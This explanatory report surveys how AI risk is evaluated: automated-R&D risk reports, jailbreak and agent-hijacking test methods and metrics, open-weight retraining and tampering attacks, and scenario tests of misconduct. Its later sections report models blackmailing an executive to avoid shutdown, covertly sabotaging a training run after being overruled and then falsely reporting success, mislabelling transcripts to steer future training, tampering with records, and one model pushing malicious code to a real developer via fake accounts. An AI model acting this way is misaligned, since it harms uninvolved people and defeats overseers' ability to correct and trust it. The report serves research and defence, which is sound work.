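Anthropic reached this point with research automation, the possibility that AI could take over the work of improving AI and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to manage. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.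 The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. Five had first answered differently, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of the five never answered the question directly, and in its original review METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

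The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so 16 people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced a unanimous "unlikely", which would not show that a catastrophe is very improbable. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%". Staff also read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and the questions in its key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could have pushed the results downwards, as could following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. It also doubted that staff could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly, since its own trials had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

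METR criticised the argument as well as the data. It argued that even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction might speed up progress enormously. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own evaluations and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a field of research. That public use was a failed search by a very large number of people, and this evidence was available only because Anthropic had already released the model.

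By the next report, in August 2026, the dispute had moved from whether AI could replace a researcher to how much it was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public research had accelerated significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

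In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but they mean that Anthropic could no longer treat the threshold as safely distant. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

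According to Mowshowitz, METR estimates that progress is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to rule out a doubling. More tests may not narrow it soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

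The evidence is also harder for outsiders to check than a set of failed tasks would be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had access to the redacted evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

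## How is behaviour tested when an adversary chooses the context?

If a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it has to rely on safeguards, and testers have to find out whether these work when a hostile person chooses the inputs. An input that gets past a model's safeguards is a *jailbreak*. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. A success rate of 5% means little on its own, because it could come from beginners typing crude requests or from specialists who spent a month on that model.

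### Specifying the attacker

A *threat model* describes the attacker that a test represents. To test its refund agent, the online shop has to decide what the attacker wants, since stealing every customer's card details would do much more harm than getting one undeserved refund. It also has to set the attacker's access (only the chat window, or attachments too), skill, budget and number of attempts before the shop blocks the account. Finally, it has to decide whether the attack is *adaptive*, meaning the attacker changes it in response to the agent's behaviour, or *static*, meaning it stays the same whatever the agent does. The goal determines what counts as success, the access determines the allowed set, and the other choices determine how well the attacker can search that set.

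In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a well-specified example, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. The attacker has less access than a user, who can write to the agent directly. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated settings such as offices and banks, with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

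In one group of tests, CAISI gave the attacker five goals. The mildest was to have the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was to have it send away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and email the user a ransom demand. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but that average counts the harmless email and the ransom attack equally, so CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately. Running a malicious program was highly damaging and often succeeded. Stealing files succeeded less often but would still do enough harm to matter.

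The attacker's skill can greatly change the result, even with the same model and the same techniques. For FAR.AI's report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500 combinations without tailoring them to any particular model. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8%) worked reliably in at least one area of danger, compared with 231 of the expert's (46%). On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%.

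Conversation length also matters. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compares single messages with longer conversations on 15 models and finds large gaps in both directions, so neither test can safely replace the other. Cisco suggests reviewing any model whose two success rates differ by more than 15 points.

### One jailbreak for each request, or one for all

Suppose a model should refuse ten particular requests. Let $s(c,r)$ be the probability that jailbreak $c$ makes it fulfil request $r$, and count anything above 0.9 as reliable. Two claims about the model sound alike:

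$$\forall r\ \exists c:\ s(c,r) > 0.9 \qquad\qquad \exists c\ \forall r:\ s(c,r) > 0.9$$

The claim on the left is that each request has some jailbreak that works on it. The claim on the right is that one jailbreak works on all ten requests, which makes it a *universal jailbreak*. The right-hand claim implies the left-hand one, but not vice versa. If each of ten jailbreaks worked 95% of the time on a different request and never on the other nine, an attacker could obtain every answer, but no single jailbreak would give more than one.

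For an attacker, the advantage of a universal jailbreak is mostly that it saves labour. If each separate jailbreak takes six hours to find, ten questions take 60 hours and an eleventh takes another six. A universal jailbreak that took 20 hours to find covers all eleven with no further searching, and it works for anyone who receives a copy. Someone trying to build a weapon will probably have many questions, so it makes sense to measure universality there. It matters much less for hijacking, where getting an agent to run one malicious program may be enough.

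In practice, testers require a universal jailbreak to work on most requests rather than all. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. This lower threshold is reasonable because an attacker can look up a missing answer elsewhere. However, a model with no universal jailbreak may still have a separate jailbreak for every request.

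Summaries of such results can easily turn "at least one" into "every". For Grok 4.5, $58 is the estimated cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and the random search behind that estimate found none that was universal in biology. Yet FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested".

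### Attacks chosen before and after the defence

A published set of attacks is fixed before the next model comes out, so developers can train against it. Real attackers can examine the released product before deciding what to try. Let $s(a,d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, and consider an invented example with two attacks and two defences.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
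| Defence A | 5% | 80% |
| Defence B | 70% | 10% |

If the attacker has to commit first, the developer answers attack 1 with defence A and attack 2 with defence B, and the attacker does no better than 10%. If the developer commits first, the attacker answers defence A with attack 2 and defence B with attack 1, and the developer can't keep the success rate below 70%. Going second never hurts:

$$\max_a \min_d s(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a s(a,d).$$

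To see why, pick any attack $a_0$ and any defence $d_0$. Then

$$\min_d s(a_0,d) \;\le\; s(a_0,d_0) \;\le\; \max_a s(a,d_0).$$

The left end is at most the right end for every choice of $a_0$ and $d_0$, so the largest possible left end is at most the smallest possible right end. The same inequality holds for the ten requests, with jailbreaks as the attacks and requests as the defences. Even the best single jailbreak always fails on at least one request, although every request has some jailbreak that works 95% of the time.

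The two sides are equal if one defence is best against every attack. A developer can also layer defences, as Timm and colleagues recommend. If A and B fail independently, attack 1 gets through both 3.5% of the time and attack 2 gets through 8% of the time. An attacker facing both layers will look for a third attack that defeats the combination, and a tester who only replays attacks 1 and 2 will miss it.

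CAISI's tests show that attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it tested resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks against this model, using a random sample of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back, so the 11% figure was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where the agent is deployed. This was one exercise on a 2024 model, and the gap between existing and new attacks may be larger or smaller for current models.

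Competitions let many people attack adaptively at once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test set built from attacks that succeeded against weak models is therefore likely to make a strong model look more robust than it is.

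The models in the competition also differed sharply, and the differences did not consistently follow capability. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies credits recent improvements in robustness mainly to developers' effort and investment, and much less to models becoming smarter. So a high best-case score is no reason to expect a good worst-case score.

Timm and colleagues left adaptive testing out of the leaderboard's first version because it is more expensive. An adaptive search has to query the target model repeatedly, which is affordable for a few requests but not for thousands of attacks on several models. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. If so, the leaderboard overstates the robustness of the best-defended models the most.

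### Success rates, repeated tries and cost

The simplest metric is the average success rate over a fixed set of attacks $F$ and requests $R$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|R|} \sum_{a \in F} \sum_{r \in R} s(a,r).$$

The average success rate across a set of attacks takes little compute to measure and is easy to measure again on each new model. But attackers don't choose attacks at random. If 19 attacks never work and the twentieth always does, the average is 5%, but someone who knows about the twentieth succeeds every time.

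Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this kind of average. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, using attacks the company gathers through public competitions. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

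The break rate per message can differ from the rate per attacker. In Gray Swan's own competition that month, 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages produced a break, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) managed at least one. The rate per message also depends on how participants spend their time, since repeating a working attack raises it and exploring new ideas usually lowers it.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come top. The index suits a company choosing a model for its staff,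 but it is hard to use as evidence of how well a model resists attackers, because a model could raise its score by answering more harmless questions while remaining just as easy to jailbreak.

Counting success within $k$ tries gives a closer estimate of what an attacker would achieve. When CAISI repeated its attacks for the five goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model-ranking company Arena ran a similar test on 15 open-weight models in December. It gave every model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each, in an offline sandbox. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries.

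As with the shop tasks in τ-bench, results varied more between requests than between runs of the same request, so extra tries helped less than the average compliance rate would suggest. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. It complied at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests, compared with the 95% expected if it were equally likely to comply with every request. Someone whose request it always refuses would need a different prompt, and Arena did not test alternative prompts.

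Arena's results also show why testers have to score an agent's actions as well as its words. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had already taken a step towards the task. A grader that looked only at the final message would have counted these as clean refusals.

Neither an average nor a rate within $k$ tries shows whether the people a developer worries about could afford a reliable attack. For this, testers can estimate the cost of finding one. The safety case for misuse safeguards described earlier used the time a paid red team needed for each answer. Timm and colleagues use money:

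$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{attacks tried before one works} \times \text{queries per attack}.$$

A hypothetical attacker tries each candidate trick on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The full formula also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

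In July 2026 this cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one by their method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. A later section covers the statistical question of how far to trust such an estimate when no universal jailbreak was found.

The ranking is more reliable than the prices. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings, but an attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemistry jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The announcement lists $24 for Grok's cheapest area, while the technical report's main estimates for Grok start at $102. All these figures cover only the cost of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

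The grader, also a language model, affects the results too. In a check against human judgement, it missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The grader did record ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so it can't have missed a third for every attack. Still, the fact that it recorded none in the random search on the four newer entries is weaker evidence than it looks.

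Measuring cost makes it possible to compare products. If one model refuses someone, they can go to another, so the public's protection depends on the cheapest model that is capable enough to help. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, so their prices need to be read alongside a capability test.

The table sorts these results by what they come closest to measuring.

| Test | Reported result | Closest to |
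|---|---|---|
| New hijacking attacks (CAISI) | Success rate of attacks made for the tested model | Worst case, within one team's effort |
| Hijacking competition (CAISI) | Whether anyone broke each model | Worst case, within the participants' effort |
| Leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Worst case over a sample of static attacks |
| Misuse benchmarks (Gray Swan) | Chance that one attempt works | Average over collected attacks |
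| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Weighted mean of refusals and harmless answers | Average over set requests and common techniques |
| Agent safety board (凤凰网科技) | Compliance in one run or within five | Average over real requests, without jailbreaks |

### When anyone can retrain the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can run it without outside filters and train it further. The allowed set for a robustness claim then includes everything an evaluator would do to bring out the model's best performance. An attacker who trains away the refusals pushes the model's attempt rate, $a(c)$ in the earlier notation, towards 1, leaving competence as the only limit on its success. Asking whether the model will help an attacker is then the same as asking whether it can do the task, so one test has to cover both.

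Developers of open-weight models had often reported how frequently the released version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these refusal rates don't account for what determined attackers would do to the model after release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

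The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After training, it did better than the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

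The hacking results barely changed. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones, which might be practical when searching public code for flaws but would risk detection on a live system.

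OpenAI's argument for release rested partly on a comparison with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about the same on a set of outside biology tests. This comparison is meant to rule out high risk, so it could fail if the retraining and testing did not bring out the model's full ability. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of that because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later attacker can restore those texts, gather more data and build better tools.

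Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what was already available. They had not retrained those other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. The more serious problem with such comparisons is that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can reach a very dangerous level without any of them looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

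Retraining can also help test models whose weights stay private. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been treated with various methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They attacked each version with prompts and with *tampering* (altering a model's weights or internal activity). The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would score about 0.25.

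| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

After representation rerouting, a test using only prompts would suggest that nearly all the knowledge was gone, but tampering brought most of it back. For six of the eight removal methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, so the knowledge was probably still there. Tamper attack resistance withstood tampering better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Tests of tampering should therefore also measure what the model can still do. *TamperBench* (2026), a common framework for such tests, scores general ability alongside harmfulness.

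Che and colleagues propose using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK's AISI, which most of the researchers had not seen, on 60 of the 65.

This observed pattern has exceptions, because a particular fine-tuning run may fail to elicit what a good prompt would. On the original Llama model, the best prompt attack outperformed every tampering attack. The unlearning experiments used only one small model, so before relying on this estimate for a much larger model, a developer should check it against held-out prompt attacks on that model.

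## Does provoking misbehaviour in a test show how a model will behave?

An agent given an ordinary job can do harm without anyone attacking it. For example, it might deceive its employer or break into an unrelated system. Testers try to find such conduct before customers do by building situations that tempt a model into it. Like a jailbreak test, this is a search for the worst case, but nobody in the scenario is trying to get past the model's safeguards. The harm comes from the model's own choices or from its willingness to go along with a dishonest employer. Because the conduct looks spontaneous, readers easily take the results as a forecast of how the model will behave in use.

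### Writing scenarios and keeping the ones that work

The tester starts with a guess, for example that an agent might sabotage work it has objected to. They write a fictional workplace with emails, files and colleagues, run the model in it and read the transcript. If the model behaves well, they raise the stakes or remove an easy way out and try again. They keep the scenarios that produce misconduct, run them many times on several models, and have a person or another model score the transcripts.

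Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used this method on 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

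A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. An auditor model runs the simulation and plays the people and tools that the tested model deals with. The researchers read the transcripts, picked scenarios with striking misconduct and ran each one 20 times per model. GPT-5.5 then sorted every transcript into a category.

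In one scenario, the model is the research agent on a fictional safety project that plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. In the message history, the agent has objected twice and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would restart the job if it was cancelled openly. It planted a file of zeros so the training had no effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

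In another scenario, the founder of a start-up that is closing down asks an agent on his laptop for help with the paperwork. Step by step, his requests escalate until he is asking the agent to help hide from the investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The table gives results for six models, out of 20 runs.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so covertly | Tampered with company records |
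|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Grok 4.3 interfered least with the experiment in the sabotage scenario but tampered with the records in nearly every run of the fraud scenario, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did roughly the reverse. A model that does whatever its employer says will look safe in the first scenario and dangerous in the second. So neither result measures a general tendency to misbehave, although Opus 4.8 did fairly well on both.

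Running a finished scenario 20 times helps show whether a single incriminating transcript was a fluke. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the scenario. A tester who tries 200 scenarios once each will collect about ten incriminating transcripts, but reruns will show that each of those scenarios produces misconduct only about one time in 20. Reruns can't correct for the choice of scenario, though. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have made it misbehave. Even tuning a scenario against a model doesn't guarantee a high rate. Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment covertly, and in the fraud scenario, where much of the development work had also used it, it tampered with the records in only 2 of 20 runs.

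While reviewing transcripts, Lynch and colleagues discovered that the scoring can also be wrong when a model's label affects how developers train future models. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train the behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said this about the label "compliant" instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. GPT-5.5, which scored the sabotage and fraud runs, gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the first prompt. The error bars on the published rates don't account for the judge's mistakes, so small differences between models mean little.

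### What a single failure refutes

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) object to much of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers credited animals with human abilities based on memorable anecdotes. They think AI researchers are repeating these mistakes by relying on selected examples, working without a clear theory and describing models in terms that imply human motives. On this view, a contrived scenario in which blackmail is almost the only option left is weak evidence of whether models tend to blackmail people.

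Defenders reply that a claim that a model never does something is false if the model does it once, however strange the circumstances. Both arguments are sound, because they concern different claims. Let $c^*$ be the scenario that the tester found, $p(c)$ the probability of misconduct in context $c$, and $D(c)$ the share of real use that context $c$ makes up. Then

$$\max_{c \in A} p(c) \;\ge\; p(c^*), \qquad \sum_{c \in A} D(c)\,p(c) \;\ge\; D(c^*)\,p(c^*).$$

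The inequality on the left supports the defenders. If Gemini 3.1 Pro interferes in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario, and that scenario lies within the allowed set, then the claim that it never interferes is false. The inequality on the right supports the critics, because the test doesn't measure $D(c^*)$. If situations like the sabotage scenario made up one in a million of a model's research sessions, they would add about one case of interference per million sessions. If they made up one in a hundred, they would add about 9,500. The practical risk therefore depends on how often such situations arise, which a report that gives 95% as "the sabotage rate" leaves out.

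Estimating $D(c^*)$ means asking whether anything similar could happen in real use, and sometimes it already has. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. Nobody had designed that situation to provoke misconduct, so the blackmail scenario is harder to dismiss as pure fiction, though the incident doesn't tell us how often such things happen.

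Better experimental design can answer part of the criticism. In the labelling experiment, Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts fixed and changed only the stated consequence, so the large change in Mythos Preview's answers must come from that consequence. This supports the claim that the model tends to let how a label will be used influence which label it gives. The claim is narrow because they chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models often have moral objections.

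A scenario also becomes less informative once developers know about it. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported much less misconduct from newer models in the original blackmail tests. However, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. A good result on a well-known scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

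### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most when a test finds no misbehaviour, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

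Let $e$ be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test. If it misbehaves at rate $b_s$ when suspicious and $b_u$ when not, the tester measures

$$m = e\,b_s + (1-e)\,b_u.$$

With $e = 0.96$, the model suspected nothing in only about four of every hundred clean runs. If suspicion always prevented misconduct ($b_s = 0$), a measured rate of 1% would be consistent with a rate of 25% among unsuspecting runs. These figures show only how bad the problem could be. Considering that a scenario might be a test is weaker than concluding that it is one, and some models may behave the same whether or not they suspect a test.

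The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it judged it a test. In the 2026 sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment at similar rates whether or not it mentioned a possible evaluation (7 of 12 runs when it did, 4 of 8 when it didn't). Neither comparison isolates the effect of suspicion, because whatever makes a model suspicious in one run may also change its behaviour in other ways.

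cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 says little about this effect. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that it did not estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint seems fair. If suspicion makes no difference to conduct, $b_s = b_u$ and the measured rate is right whatever the value of $e$. Without an estimate of the difference, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good score.

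A model may also believe that the people and systems around it are simulated, yet not think that anyone is testing its conduct. This can make it behave worse in a test than in real use, because it might attack a company it believes is fictional but leave the same company alone if it believed it was real. The cyber tests of 2026 showed that models weren't good at telling simulations from reality, so testers can discount such misconduct less confidently.

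### Capability tests that revealed conduct

In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well models could hack by having them retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the models had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The developers' filters against hacking were off, as is standard in a best-case test.

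According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

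In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that its target downloaded software from a certain project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 bypassed the site's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried again. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

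Nobody had written this scenario to provoke misconduct, so the objection to contrived temptations is much weaker here. AISI had removed the filters around the model but left its alignment training in place. The incident therefore refutes any claim that Mythos 5 never attacks uninvolved people, and it is a reason to worry about similar jobs, such as long, unsupervised security work with an internet connection.

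The 21% rate at which Mythos 5 went out of bounds in AISI's tests is not an estimate for ordinary sessions. AISI had asked it to spend a long time breaking into networks, without the usual filters. Some of the tasks were also faulty because their instructions prohibited the only intended route. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack that route anyway. AISI also investigated and published these 43 runs because something had gone wrong in them. If, to use an invented figure, sessions of this kind made up one in 10,000 of a model's uses and went wrong at the same rate, there would be about 21 cases per million uses. A real figure would have to come from records of actual use.

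Another set of incidents shows how much the denominator matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured environment had connected it to the internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but neither figure is a rate for ordinary customers. Anthropic's figure is low partly because most of the runs could not have produced an incident, and in many of them the model had no internet access and no reason to hack anything.

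How much these cases reveal about the models is disputed. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" (quoted by Nathan Calvin in a list of criticisms reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic later backed away from this claim. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This account is better, because the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they continued despite signs that the systems were real.

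### Replaying the incident

In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They summarised the run so far, added facts indicating that the developer was a real person and the internet was real, then let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model about the developer.

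With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but with 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This strongly supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers to questions may not match its conduct as an agent, because a questionnaire would have given Mythos 5 a good score in the same situation where it attacked.

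The model often had poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the developer wasn't real. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had little direct information about that training. They advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while saying that he was simulated.

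The researchers then used Petri to build 100 new scenarios. Each gave the model a simulated hacking challenge and a summary of failed attempts, and they measured whether the model would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
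| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

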